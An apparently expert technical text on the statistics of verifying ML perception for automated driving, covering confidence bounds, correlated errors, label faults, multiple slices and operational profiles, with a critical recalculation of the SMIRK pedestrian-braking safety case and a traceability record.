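For some requirements, failures have to be so rare that a passing test would normally contain none. If each trial fails with probability *p*, the probability of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To support the claim that the failure probability is below *p* at 95% confidence, this must be no more than 0.05:

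n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 / p

The approximation works because ln(0.05) is about −3.0 and, for small *p*, ln(1 − p) is close to −p. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021) derive the same rule for automated driving in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*. At 99.99% confidence, the 3 becomes 9.2.

Stricter requirements need more trials. Showing that the 95% in goal G2 is met takes 59 independent frames without a miss, and Pai's limit of 0.1 misses per image for the taxiing aircraft takes 29 images. The limit for a whole approach to a sign, 2 × 10⁻⁴, takes about 15,000 approaches without a missed sign.

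The lane-centring study starts from a failure probability of 10⁻⁸ per hour. Showing that a system meets this threshold takes 300 million hours of driving without a failure, which is about 34,000 years, or 33 billion kilometres at the study's speed. A thousand cars driving day and night would take 34 years. A single failure would raise the total to about 474 million hours. The same model has to drive all of these hours, so a team that retrains weekly would need about 1.8 million cars to finish before the next version.

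Gottschalk and colleagues estimate how many labelled frames it would take to show directly that an automated car's perception is safer than a human driver. They start from German traffic in 2019, which had about one death per 250 million kilometres driven. They then assume that the car must be 10 to 100 times safer than a person and that perception is only one source of fatal accidents. Their estimate is between 1.5 trillion and 23,000 trillion frames. Labelling the lower number would cost €1.16 trillion, about a third of Germany's economic output that year. They acknowledge that several of the factors are guesses, but even the most favourable combination requires an infeasible number of frames.

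Redundancy looks like a way out. If two detectors each miss one pedestrian in 10,000 and their misses are independent, both miss the same one only once in 100 million. Testing each detector to 10⁻⁴ takes about 30,000 trials. The approximation that Gottschalk and colleagues give for two detectors with the same failure probability shows how fragile this is:

p(both fail) ≈ ρ p + p²

Here ρ is the correlation between the failures of the two detectors in this example. At ρ = 0.6, they fail together about six times in 100,000, which is 6,000 times as often as if they were independent. In experiments on small images, Gottschalk and colleagues measured correlations of 0.58 and 0.65 between pairs of networks that differed in training data, architecture and starting weights. Special training could remove the correlation, but it made the individual networks worse. Showing that the correlation is low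 enough takes about as much data as testing the whole system directly. The networks in these experiments were simple image classifiers. A camera and a radar may fail more independently, but the team has to demonstrate that.

### Counting frames or pedestrians

The exact formula assumes that the trials are independent. Suppose the 10,000 pedestrians in the larger test are really 500 people, each filmed in 20 consecutive frames. If the detector either finds each person in all 20 frames or misses them in all 20, the test contains 500 independent results, of which 470 are successes. The lower bound falls from 0.936 to about 0.92, so the test no longer supports the claim.

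Real detectors lie in between. A common approximation divides the number of frames by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of frames per person and ρ is the correlation between results for the same person. With 20 frames per person and a correlation of 0.3, the 10,000 frames are equivalent to about 1,500 independent ones, and the bound is just under 0.93.

Language-model testers have the same problem when several questions concern one passage of text. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends standard errors that treat each group of questions as a cluster, and warns that published intervals calculated without them are probably too narrow. The software library *evalci* (2026) repeatedly draws random samples of whole clusters instead of single answers. For driving data, the cluster would be a person, a stretch of road or a whole recording. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* found in simulations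 that these corrections can fail when there are only a few clusters.

Thinning the video is simpler. Gottschalk and colleagues keep one frame for every one to ten metres driven because they assume that little correlation remains after ten metres. They call this assumption ad hoc, and it would fail on a 30-metre stretch of worn lane paint.

Recall may be the wrong quantity to measure, even if the bound on it is correct. In simulated driving, *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) found that more frequent detection reduced collisions only up to a detection rate of about 75%, and that the length of the gaps between detections mattered much more. A team with a requirement on gap length can use the same formula by treating each complete encounter with a pedestrian as one trial, which fails if any gap is too long.

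### Missing and wrong labels

The test measures recall against human labels. If the annotators overlook a pedestrian, the test records no miss when the detector overlooks them too, and a false alarm when the detector finds them. People who are hard for an annotator to see are often hard for the detector to see as well, so overlooked pedestrians tend to make measured recall higher than true recall.

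*Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) found that KITTI, a widely used driving dataset, has missing boxes, misplaced boxes and wrong classes, mostly on small objects. If the labels include 1,000 pedestrians but miss another 20, and the detector finds five of those 20, its recall is 945 out of 1,020, or 0.926, and even the raw score is below the threshold.

Teams that correct the labels also have to check the corrections. *From Label Error Detection to Correction* (2025) reports that expert annotators audited 200 randomly chosen images with corrected KITTI labels and found two pedestrians still missing from the labels, a miss rate of 2 in 379, or about 0.5%. With only two misses, this estimate is imprecise, and the 95% upper bound on the rate is about 1.7%. In the pedestrian example, the score exceeds the threshold by only one percentage point, so an audit of this size could not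 rule out that missing labels account for the difference.

### Many slices and a tuned cut-off

A team that sets a threshold for each partial domain has to test each one separately. If it divides the 1,000 pedestrians into 20 slices of 50, a perfect score on a slice supports a recall of at least 0.94, but a single miss lowers that bound to 0.91. A detector with a true recall of 0.99 in every slice has a 61% chance of a perfect score on one slice and about four chances in 100,000 of a perfect score on all 20.

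Each 95% bound has up to a 5% chance of being wrong, so with 20 independent slices, the chance that at least one bound is wrong can reach 64%. This matters if a later calculation uses all the bounds, as in *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (2025), which divides α by the number of slices so that the bounds all hold at once with 95% confidence. With 20 slices, α falls from 0.05 to 0.0025, and the smallest slice that can support a recall of 0.93 grows from 42 pedestrians to 83, with no misses in either case.

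The correction is unnecessary if the claim is that every slice meets the threshold and the team rejects the model when any slice fails its test. One substandard slice makes that claim false, and that slice has at most a 5% chance of passing, however many others there are. The correction is needed if the team uses the results to restrict the ODD to the slices that passed. If all 20 slices are slightly below the threshold, up to one will pass by chance on average, and any slice left in the ODD will be substandard.

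*evalci* offers two standard corrections for such selections, applied across all comparisons, including those the user might prefer not to report. Holm's method limits the chance of any false approval, while the Benjamini-Hochberg method limits the expected share of false approvals among the approved. Holm's method suits a safety claim better, because one wrongly approved slice may be enough to hurt someone.

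The classification cut-off creates a similar opportunity. Suppose the team lowers the cut-off on the test data until the detector finds 930 of the 1,000 pedestrians. The true recall at that cut-off is about as likely to be below 0.93 as above it. If the team had decided in advance to continue until the detector found 944, the bound on recall would remain valid, because lowering the cut-off can only add detections. This reasoning does not apply to precision, which can rise or fall as the cut-off moves. A cut-off chosen for its high precision on the test data will therefore usually have lower precision on new data.

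The cleanest solution is to set the cut-off on the internal test data and freeze it before running the verification test. *Proactive Routing to Interpretable Surrogates with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (2026) uses about 300 calibration cases to set a cut-off for handing inputs to a simpler model. At 90% confidence, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.8% with no failures in 300 cases and 15% with 10 failures in 100 cases.

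### Test data chosen to make the model fail

The bound is also valid only if the test pedestrians are a random sample of those the car will meet. A larger sample does not correct a mismatch. For example, 10,000 pedestrians filmed by day provide no evidence about performance at night. *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components* (Sahu and Carlan, 2024) shows how much a score can change when only the test data differ.

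One approach is based on an idea from ordinary software testing, where a good test case is one likely to reveal a defect. Under this approach, a good test dataset contains inputs likely to cause problems, and an adequate one reveals defects of every safety-critical kind that the engineers have identified. The engineers look for gaps in the data, add examples to fill them and measure the model again. If the score drops, the new examples have exposed a weakness and are worth keeping.

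This approach was tried on a stop-sign recogniser and a model that marks the pixels of railway tracks. The track model's score is mean intersection over union, which measures how well the marked areas overlap with the correct ones.

| Model and test data | Measure | Original data | Changed data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop signs, artificial snow | Missed signs | 3.33% | 32.6% |
| Stop signs, images synthesised to fill coverage gaps | Missed signs | 3.33% | 98.33% |
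| Stop signs, other images altered to resemble them to the model | False alarms | Not measured | 25.82% |
| Railway tracks, artificial fog | Overlap | 57.68% | 43.87% |
| Railway tracks, random noise | Overlap | 57.89% | About 4.9% |

All the changed data were synthetic, because Sahu and Carlan lacked the resources to collect real images. The miss rate of 98.33% on images built to trigger unusual patterns inside the network may have little bearing on performance on real roads. Snow and fog are more plausible, though artificial snow differs from real snow. The original railway data did not include fog, and covered 712 of 714 possible pairs of labels (99.7%) only because the list of labels was incomplete.

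Whether a model meets a fixed threshold can depend on the mix of images in the test set. The stop-sign model has a recall of 96.67% on the original images and 67.4% on images with artificial snow. On a test set that combines the two, it meets a 95% threshold only if snowy images make up less than about 5.7% of the set. Without changing the model, a diligent team could therefore turn a pass into a fail by adding difficult images, or a team under pressure could remove them to get a pass. A threshold needs to specify the test data, including the mix of conditions, as precisely as the required score.

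Like the verification data in AMLAS, such a test set over-represents hard cases, so the team also needs a random sample from the ODD to calculate a confidence bound for ordinary driving. When the model fails in snow, the team can retrain it, exclude snow from the ODD or have the car detect snow and respond.

Sahu and Carlan tried the last of these with a runtime monitor, software that rejects inputs unlike the training data. The miss rate fell to 7.9% among the snowy images the monitor accepted. They don't report how many images it rejected. A monitor that rejected nearly everything could produce the same miss rate, but the car could then rarely use the detector in snow.

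### Weighting robustness by an operational profile

If the test data have the wrong mix of conditions, one can try to correct the mix afterwards. An operational profile is a probability distribution over the inputs that a system will receive in use. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, combine such a profile with tests of robustness to small changes in the input. They estimate λ, the probability that the model misclassifies the next random input:

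λ = Σ Opᵢ λᵢ

The method divides the space of possible inputs into cells small enough that every point in a cell should have the same correct label. Opᵢ is the probability that an input in operation falls into cell *i*, estimated from the density of the collected data. λᵢ is the share of inputs in that cell that the model gets wrong, estimated by testing the model on random points in the cell.

Their simplest example uses points on a square divided into 62,500 cells. The ordinary test error is 1.80%, but the method estimates λ at 0.4891%, with a 97.5% upper bound of 0.4899%, little more than a quarter of the test error. The method assumes that the collected data represent the operational profile. If the test points also represent it, the test error is a direct estimate of λ, and it is hard to see why a sound upper bound should be so far below the test error.

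Dong and colleagues take the difference as a sign that the model is robust. Part of the difference may come from how they treat cells that contain no labelled example, for which they use the majority vote of the model's own predictions as the correct answer. If the model is wrong throughout such a cell, the method counts all its predictions there as correct. The narrow bound also accounts only for sampling error in the calculation, not for the chance that one of its seven assumptions is false. The published bound follows only if the column labelled "variance" contains standard deviations. If the column contains variances, the bound should be about 0.88%.

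Images have far too many cells to visit, so Dong and colleagues compress the images to a few dimensions, estimate the profile in that compressed space and test the inputs around a sample of images. They compare ordinary training with adversarial training, in which the model learns from images altered to cause errors. MNIST contains handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10 contains small colour photographs.

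| Dataset and training | Test error | Estimated λ |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | 2.35% | 0.047% |
| MNIST, adversarial | 2.12% | 0.018% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 8.54% | 31.5% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | 16.28% | 9.7% |

On CIFAR-10, test error and estimated λ rank the models in opposite orders. Adversarial training nearly doubled the test error but reduced the estimated λ by more than two-thirds. Which model is safer depends on the images it will receive. The estimate of λ assumes that inputs vary uniformly at random within each small region. Camera images may vary differently, for example because of glare or a dirty lens, so the safety case would have to justify this assumption.

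Dong and colleagues also applied the method to two robots, but they published those reliability estimates only as graphs. On a simulated underwater vehicle that recognises six kinds of object, adversarial training improved the estimated reliability but lowered mean average precision from 0.917 to 0.854. On a real ground robot that recognises five traffic signs, it lowered mean average precision from 0.988 to 0.801, and they warn that such a large loss can outweigh the gain in robustness. Average precision for one-way signs fell from 0.990 to 0.520.

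The best check on the method used a medical model with only 11 inputs, which predicts how severe COVID-19 will be in cancer patients. The method's estimate agreed with the result of 100,000 direct random samples, which gives some support for the method on problems with few inputs. For camera images, an ordinary random sample with correct labels is still easier to defend as evidence.

### Combining test results with evidence from operation

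A test on a random sample from the ODD does not account for the fact that the car may leave the ODD or notice some of its own errors, both of which affect safety on the road. In *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety*, Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022) account for both, and for wrong labels, in one calculation.

An invented example is a stop-sign detector for German roads. Tests must show with 99.99% confidence that the probability of missing a sign without warning the rest of the car is below 0.002. On 100,000 test images, each with a stop sign, a miss rate of 0.002 would mean 200 misses on average. To meet the requirement, the detector must miss fewer than 149 signs.

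Kläs and colleagues then estimate that the car is outside the ODD for 0.0005 of inputs, for example because it has crossed into France. Nobody can test a detector on everything outside its ODD, so they assume that it always fails there. If *q* is the upper bound on the miss rate from testing, *o* the out-of-scope probability and *d* the share of misses that the car detects itself, the requirement becomes:

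q (1 − o − d) + o ≤ 0.002

Without self-detection, *d* is zero and *q* can be at most 0.0015. In the example, runtime checks catch 85 of 200 misses, which gives a lower bound on *d* of about 0.30 and raises the limit on *q* to 0.0021. A GPS check that detects most trips abroad cuts the undetected out-of-scope cases by about half and raises the limit to 0.0025.

For wrong labels they again assume the worst, that every faulty label hides a miss. A label-fault rate of 0.001 therefore lowers each limit by 0.001:

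| Evidence included | Limit on *q* | Limit with label faults |
|---|---|---|
| Testing alone | 0.0020 | 0.0010 |
| Testing and out-of-scope use | 0.0015 | 0.0005 |
| The above and detection of misses | 0.0021 | 0.0011 |
| The above and the GPS check | 0.0025 | 0.0015 |

For testing alone, the number of misses must be below 64 instead of below 149. At a label-fault rate of 0.002, even a test with no misses could not support the claim. A team in that position would gain more from checking labels than from collecting more images.

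The calculation shows an engineer how much of the 0.002 each weakness uses up, and it counts the benefit of runtime checks in the same units as test results. But its inputs differ in quality. The miss rate comes from a statistical test, whereas the out-of-scope probability, which uses up a quarter of the 0.002, rests partly on expert judgement. The bounds on *q* and *d* each hold with 99.99% confidence, so the confidence that both hold is slightly lower, at 99.98%. Kläs and colleagues name correlated data as a threat but do not include it in the formula. If the 100,000 images show only 5,000 different signs, the limit of 149 misses is too high.

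In this example, the out-of-scope probability rises with time because authorities redesign signs and streets change. As it rises, testing has to demonstrate a lower miss rate, even though the detector and its test results remain the same. Without the GPS check, no test result can support the claim once the out-of-scope probability reaches 0.002.

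## A complete example: the SMIRK pedestrian-braking system

Unlike the studies discussed so far, the safety case for SMIRK, an automatic emergency brake for pedestrians, covers the whole path from a hazard to a test result. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) describes how a two-year Swedish project built the system and used AMLAS to argue that its ML component is safe. The paper concludes that the component meets all its requirements. The example and its detector are several years old, but the test counts are public, so anyone can recalculate the results. The recalculation contradicts part of the paper's conclusion.

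SMIRK exists only in the driving simulator ESI Pro-SiVIC. RISE, the Swedish research institute that maintains the code, warns that nobody may use it in a real vehicle. The safety case covers only the ML part and assumes that the rest of the development complies with ISO 26262, the main functional-safety standard for cars. The ODD is deliberately limited to a country road in clear daylight, a top speed of 70 km/h, no other traffic, and at most one pedestrian, who stands still or moves in a straight line at constant speed.

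### How SMIRK decides to brake

1. The radar detects an object, and the software calculates the time to collision. If this is under four seconds, the latest camera image goes to the pedestrian detector.
2. The detector, a neural network of a widely used type called YOLOv5, draws a box around any pedestrian it finds.
3. An anomaly detector checks whether the contents of the box resemble the training images.
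4. A few fixed rules reject physically impossible results, such as a pedestrian in mid-air.
5. If the detection survives these checks, the car brakes at full force.

The anomaly detector is an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a small set of numbers (here 1,024) and then reconstructs the image from them. The reconstruction is less accurate for images unlike those it was trained on. If the mean squared difference between the original and the reconstruction exceeds 0.004, SMIRK treats the object as an anomaly and leaves the braking to the driver.

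A rejection is permanent, even if later images of the same object look normal. Borg and colleagues justify this rule on the grounds that each scenario in the ODD contains only one object. They also switch the anomaly detector off for objects closer than 10 metres, where it could not reliably tell a cylinder from a person.

### Two hazards and four numeric limits

The project team identified two hazards, both of which can be fatal. SMIRK may miss a pedestrian, or it may brake for something that is not a pedestrian, which the team calls ghost braking. The team rated a missed pedestrian as easier to control because the driver can still brake, whereas a driver can do nothing about ghost braking.

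Four of the resulting performance requirements set limits on detection errors:

- Within 80 metres, the component identifies pedestrians with an accuracy of 93%.
- Within 50 metres, it misses no more than 7%.
- Within 80 metres, it produces at most 0.1% false positives per image, or one per 1,000 images.
- In 99% of sequences of five consecutive images, it misses a pedestrian within 80 metres in no more than one of the five.

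Two further requirements are that the position error must not exceed 50 centimetres and that SMIRK must process at least 10 images per second. SMIRK meets both easily. Its largest position error on the verification data was 12.8 centimetres, and the slowest image analysis in the system tests took 52 milliseconds.

The 80-metre figure is reasonable, since a car at 70 km/h covers 78 metres in four seconds. The error limits have a weaker basis, because no calculation connects them to an acceptable rate of collisions. The 93% comes from an example in the AMLAS guidance, and the team adapted the others from earlier papers on pedestrian detection and checked that they were feasible. However, the limit on sequences improves on the one-frame-in-five rule of Gauerhof and colleagues, because nobody can read it as an average over a whole video.

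Four robustness requirements have no numerical performance targets of their own. Within 50 metres, the component must "perform as required in all situations" in the ODD and identify pedestrians regardless of their upright pose, size or appearance.

### The data and the traceability matrix

The simulator offered eight human figures and five geometric shapes. The team filmed each figure in 616 scenarios that varied its speed, direction and position, and each shape in 20, always from a stationary car. No figure or shape appears in more than one dataset:

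| Dataset | Figures | Shapes |
|---|---|---|
| Development | Casual man, business-casual woman, businessman | Cylinder |
| Internal test | Casual woman, business-casual man | Sphere, cone |
| Verification | Businesswoman, child, male road worker | Cube, pyramid |

Engineers from a company that had not helped to develop the model led the verification.

A traceability matrix has the 12 ML requirements as rows and 19 data requirements as columns. A marked cell means the data requirement helps to satisfy the ML requirement. For example, the 7% limit on misses traces only to the data requirement that the images include every type of pedestrian in the ODD. The requirement to perform throughout the ODD traces to seven data requirements, including one for partial views of pedestrians.

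The matrix marks the limit on five-image sequences as unrelated to the data requirements, although testing that limit requires unbroken sequences of images. It also has no column for the twentieth data requirement, which calls for both positive and negative examples and is relevant to ghost braking.

These trace links run from requirements to data and do not include test results. The argument makes only one claim about the results, that they demonstrate the ML safety requirements, and cites the verification results as its solution. The diagram therefore does not show which result supports which limit.

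### Results on 208,884 verification images

| Requirement | Limit used in the test | Internal test, with anomaly detector | Verification, detector alone | Verification, with anomaly detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True-positive rate within 80 m | At least 93% | 95.9% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Miss rate within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.31% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False positives per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.012% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
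| Five-image sequences with two or more misses, within 80 m | At most 3% | 0.24% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The pedestrian detector alone produced twice as many false positives as the limit allows. The developers had set its cut-off to meet the 0.1% limit on part of the development data, where the only shape was a cylinder. The cut-off did not meet the limit when verification included new shapes, and pyramids caused about half of the 330 false positives. The anomaly detector rejected every cube and pyramid and reduced the total to 23.

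In exchange, SMIRK missed many more pedestrians. The miss rate within 50 metres rose about eighteenfold, and so did the share of sequences with repeated misses. Almost none of this was visible in the internal test, where the anomaly detector added 20 misses within 50 metres, compared with 2,762 in verification. This shows why AMLAS calls for verification data that the developers have never used.

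The requirement allows repeated misses in 1% of sequences, but the test in the last row allows 3%, and Borg and colleagues do not explain the difference. SMIRK with its anomaly detector has repeated misses in 2.3% of sequences, so it passes the test but fails the requirement. Without the anomaly detector, it meets the limit on sequences but not the one on false positives, so neither version meets all four requirements as written.

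### Recalculating the metrics

The published true-positive rate of 94.4% divides the 149,214 correct detections within 80 metres by all 158,066 images at that range, including 5,880 that show no pedestrian, so it is not recall. Dividing by only the 152,186 images that show a pedestrian gives a recall of 98.0%. A perfect detector would score only 96.3% on the published measure, and adding more images without pedestrians, such as pictures of pyramids, would lower its score further.

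This choice makes the test stricter, so it does not endanger the result, but it can lead readers to compare the wrong figures. Borg and colleagues report 99.4% for the child, dividing by the images that show the child. That figure should be compared with the overall 98.0%, not the 94.4%.

The published tables also give two different counts of misses within 50 metres with the anomaly detector, 2,972 and 2,927. Without the anomaly detector, SMIRK found a pedestrian in 86,847 images at this range and missed one in another 165, so 87,012 images show a pedestrian. With it, SMIRK found 84,085, so the correct count is 2,927. The figure of 2,972 is the correct count for 80 metres and was probably repeated in the wrong row. As a share of the images that show a pedestrian, the miss rate is 3.4% instead of 3.2%, still well below 7%.

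False positives per image is a poor measure of ghost braking, because 97% of the verification images contain a pedestrian. If pyramids caused about 165 of the detector's false positives, the detector raised a false alarm in at least 2.8% of the images without a pedestrian, whereas the published rate over all images is 0.21%. The anomaly detector removed all of these alarms, but the evidence comes from only 40 crossings by cubes and pyramids. Even if those were a random sample of the objects SMIRK might encounter, 40 crossings without a false alarm would only show, with 95% confidence, that fewer than about 7% of crossings cause one.

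### The road worker

All 2,762 of the extra misses are within 50 metres, and most of them involve one figure. These are the misses at all distances:

| Figure | Detector alone | With anomaly detector | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Businesswoman | 74 | 87 | 13 |
| Child | 4,126 | 4,329 | 203 |
| Male road worker | 54 | 2,600 | 2,546 |

The road worker accounts for 92% of the increase. He is easy to overlook in the published results, which list him only as "males" because he is the only man in the verification data.

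When SMIRK misses him, he is nearly always within 50 metres. The number of images of him at that range is not published, but he and the child go through the same 616 scenarios. If he appears at that range about as often as the child does, his miss rate there, calculated in the same way as the published one, is about 8.4%, which is above the 7% limit.

Borg and colleagues examine the images of the child separately, as "the most troublesome slice of data", and show that SMIRK still meets the performance requirements on them. But in 4,035 of the images where SMIRK misses the child, the child is more than 80 metres away, where none of the limits apply. Within 50 metres, SMIRK misses the child in 0.81% of images, about a tenth of the rate for the road worker.

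The likely cause is the anomaly detector's training data, which showed three adults in casual or business clothes. Work clothes may have differed too much from those examples. The requirement to identify pedestrians irrespective of their appearance should rule out this kind of failure.

A single early rejection prevents SMIRK from braking for the rest of the encounter. If the published counts treat each image separately, SMIRK may therefore fail to brake for the road worker in more than 8.4% of encounters.

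The size of the verification set gives little protection against such a failure. The set has 208,884 images but only 1,848 pedestrian scenarios and three pedestrian figures, so the sample size for a claim about appearance is three. In defence of the design, the ODD contains only the eight figures in the simulator's catalogue, and three is a large share of them. But with so few figures, the road worker is also a substantial part of the ODD.

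### Pedestrians at the edge of the image

The verification team also tested a slice of partly hidden pedestrians, whose box touches the edge of the image because they are entering or leaving the camera's view. The detector alone found the pedestrian in 866 of 1,031 such images, a recall of 0.84. The detector and the anomaly detector together found 805, a recall of 0.78. The resulting miss rate of 22% is about three times the 7% limit.

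Borg and colleagues nevertheless conclude that SMIRK meets the robustness requirements. They argue that accuracy on the internal test data is consistent across all slices except this one. They describe the weaker result as expected because detectors are known to struggle with partly hidden objects, and they record it in a log of erroneous behaviour that designers of other vehicle systems can use. This may explain the failure, but it doesn't show that the requirement is met. The log would help the safety case if it led to a narrower claim or another safeguard.

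The project's own matrix links performance throughout the ODD to data with partial views, which suggests that the requirement covers more than pedestrians who are completely in view. People at the edge of the image can also be in danger. The camera has a 45-degree field of view, so at 10 metres the edge is only about 4 metres to the side. Someone running at 4 metres per second would cover that distance in a second, just as a car at 36 km/h arrived.

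Poorly fitting boxes do not explain the result either. SMIRK counts a detection as correct only if its box and the true box overlap by at least half of their combined area. Among these images, the detector alone had 165 misses but only 22 false positives from poorly fitting boxes, so it drew no box in at least 143 cases.

The slice is too small for this weakness to push SMIRK over the overall limit. Even if SMIRK had missed the pedestrian in all 1,031 images, its miss rate within 50 metres would have been at most about 4.0%, below the 7% limit. SMIRK therefore fails the robustness requirement if the limit applies to each slice, as in the partial domains of Shahbeigi and colleagues, but passes if it applies only to the average.

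### Tests of the whole braking system

The team also tested the complete system in 38 simulated scenarios, 25 with a pedestrian and 13 with a shape, and repeated them with random changes of up to 10%. SMIRK never braked for a shape. In all 25 original pedestrian scenarios, it braked as soon as the radar reported a time to collision under four seconds, and it avoided a collision in 23. The other two also count as passes because the requirement is to brake when a collision is imminent, not to prevent every collision.

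In one of the two collisions, a pedestrian started 15 metres away, and the car slowed from 11 to 3.1 metres per second before impact. In the other, a pedestrian 20 metres away ran towards a car travelling at 16 metres per second, and the car hit the pedestrian at 15.99 metres per second. If the car had begun braking at 7 metres per second squared when the pedestrian was 20 metres away, it would have slowed to about 6 metres per second by impact. The brakes must therefore have taken effect just before impact. The reported delay of zero does not rule this out, because the delay is measured only from when the radar reports the danger.

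The scenarios are 25 of the 2,430 possible combinations. Borg and colleagues say that every pair of values, such as a particular figure and a particular direction, occurs in at least one scenario. That is impossible, because six figures and five directions make 30 pairs and each scenario covers only one of them.

SMIRK braked for the road worker in all four of his scenarios. This is encouraging, but he did not stand still or start in the middle of the road in any of them. Four successes are also compatible with a high failure rate. A system that fails in a quarter of encounters would pass four independent tests about 32% of the time.

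### Lessons from the project

Simulated data made it easy to vary the pedestrians but contained very few objects that SMIRK could mistake for one. Nothing appears in the simulator unless someone adds it, and the background hardly changes apart from moving clouds. Training images with cylinders were essential for teaching the detector to distinguish pedestrians from shapes. Borg and colleagues consider it an open question how to specify enough negative examples for a simulator. The radar data were also simplified, with one signature for all pedestrians and another for all shapes, which may have affected the system tests.

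The team also spent a lot of time agreeing on what the metrics meant. A box that covers only part of a pedestrian counts as a false positive, although braking would be the right response. The team therefore reserved "false positive" for the model's output and used "ghost braking" for the car's behaviour. The 23 remaining false positives came from images of pedestrians, so a safety engineer would be wrong to count them as 23 cases of ghost braking.

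Choosing which version of a model to keep also involves a safety decision. By default, YOLOv5 ranks versions mostly by how well their boxes fit across a range of strict overlap thresholds. The SMIRK team ranked them only by average precision at an overlap threshold of 0.5, because a simpler measure is easier to explain in a safety case. This ranking does not reflect differences between groups of pedestrians.

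The team needed several attempts to get the anomaly detector to work. When it processed the whole camera image, it detected nightfall or heavy fog but not a cone on the road, because the background dominated the reconstruction error. It worked better when the team cut out the detected object and stretched it to a standard shape.

Some obstacles were legal and financial. Industrial partners feared liability, so the project removed most of the information about who had contributed what. Borg and colleagues acknowledge this as a threat to the validity of their work. Nobody in the project offered to store the 185 gigabytes of data permanently, but AI Sweden, a national non-profit organisation, eventually agreed to.

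### Extensions since publication

*PCICF* (Gu, Cabrero-Daniel and colleagues, 2025) extends the SMIRK data with MoreSMIRK, a set of 104 simulated sequences with up to three pedestrians crossing from each side. The researchers created it because they judged that scenes with a single pedestrian do not represent what a car meets at a city junction. They use it as a dictionary for recognising types of crossing in real video, and they do not retest SMIRK's braking or revise its safety case. Groups of pedestrians are outside SMIRK's ODD, so the new data do not contradict the original argument, but they could be a starting point for extending the ODD to city streets.

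AI Sweden's *SMIRK and MoreSMIRK datasets*, the catalogue entry for the data, states that the safety case "constitutes proof that SMIRK's ML component has achieved its safety goals". The published counts do not support that claim. The code is public, but the catalogue offers the images only to AI Sweden's partners. Other readers can therefore check the arithmetic but cannot see the images in which SMIRK missed the road worker.

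## Recording which test run supports which claim

The SMIRK safety argument does not show which test result supports which limit. That is tolerable for one model and one paper, but a team that retrains every week needs a record linking each claim to the exact test that supports it, and to the model and data used in that test.

### The chain of trace links

The chain starts with a hazard, which leads to a system requirement and then to an ML safety requirement. A training run uses a dataset version to produce a model file. A test run applies the file to test data and calculates a metric. The report containing this metric is the evidence for a claim. The experiment tracker usually holds everything from the dataset to the metric, and safety engineers' tools hold the rest, so somebody has to link the records in the two places.

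The test run depends on the model file, the verification data and the metric definition taken from the ML safety requirement. If any of these differs from what the claim assumes, even a genuine score can fail to support the claim.

Trace links take work to create and maintain, and there is some evidence from ordinary software that the work is worth doing. Patrick Mäder describes an experiment in *Grand Challenges of Traceability*, a collection of workshop papers edited by Antoniol, Cleland-Huang and colleagues (2017). The 71 participants did programming tasks on two existing projects, half of the tasks with trace links and half without. With the links, they were 24% faster on average and produced 50% more correct solutions. These were programming tasks, so the result may not apply to people reviewing a safety case.

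Checking the links by hand may not help much. In the same collection, Bhushan Chitre and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people corrected links that a program had proposed. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, the corrections did not improve the links.

### An example record

The table shows an invented record for the stop-sign detector, with shortened hashes and run identifiers. SHA-256 is a standard function that turns a file of any size into a 64-character string called a hash. Changing a single pixel changes the hash, so a reviewer can use it to check that a file is the one in the record.

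| Item | Entry | In the experiment tracker? |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | H-03: the car drives past a stop sign without stopping | No field |
| System requirement | SR-07, issue 4: the car recognises stop signs in time to stop | No field |
| ML safety requirement | MLR-02, issue 2: recall of at least 0.95 within 80 metres of a sign | No field |
| ODD | ODD-01, issue 3; this record covers dry roads in daylight | No field |
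| Metric definition | Frames with a correct detection, divided by frames with a sign; box overlap at least 0.5; detector cut-off 0.41, fixed on 4 May 2026 | Only in the evaluation code |
| Why the metric fits | Analysis note AN-11: how many frames the car needs to recognise a sign in time | No field |
| Training run | Run 7c41…, code commit 3e9a1f7, training data version 12 | Run yes; data only if logged |
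| Model file | Version 14, SHA-256 b82d…40f6 | Version yes; the team adds the hash |
| Verification data | Version 3: 2,000 signs, one random frame of each, SHA-256 5f07…c9a3 | Name and a short hash, if logged |
| Test run | Run e05b…, evaluation code commit 91c7d02, 12 May 2026 | Yes |
| Threshold | 95% lower confidence bound of at least 0.95 | No field |
| Result | 1,924 signs found and 76 missed; recall 0.962; lower bound 0.954; threshold met | Names and numbers, if logged |
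| Evidence | Sn1: verification report, issue 5, with the detector's output for every frame | Output file, if logged |
| Claim | G2.1: model version 14 meets MLR-02 on dry roads in daylight | No field |
| Approval | Name and role of the assurance engineer, 15 May 2026 | Free-text tag |

The claim includes the model version, so nobody can mistake the record for evidence about version 15. The record also includes the number of misses, which lets a reviewer recalculate the bound. The detector passes with up to 83 misses on 2,000 signs, so this result is seven misses below the limit.

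### What experiment trackers store

The third column of the table is based on MLflow, an open-source tracker. To record a run, the developer's code has to call MLflow's logging functions or switch on automatic logging. The records stay on the machine that ran the code unless someone sets up a shared server, so a safety team may never see them.

The model registry, a catalogue of finished models, gives each model a version number and a link to the run or notebook that produced it. According to MLflow, a user can trace exactly how a model was trained, including the data and settings used. This is possible only if the developer logged the data and settings.

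Logging a dataset in MLflow takes a separate call, which stores a name, a digest (a short hash), the source and, for some types of data, the column types and summary statistics. For an ordinary table, the summary statistics are the number of rows and the number of elements, according to the MLflow source code. If the developer doesn't specify a source, MLflow records the location of the code that created the dataset, which is little help in finding the data.

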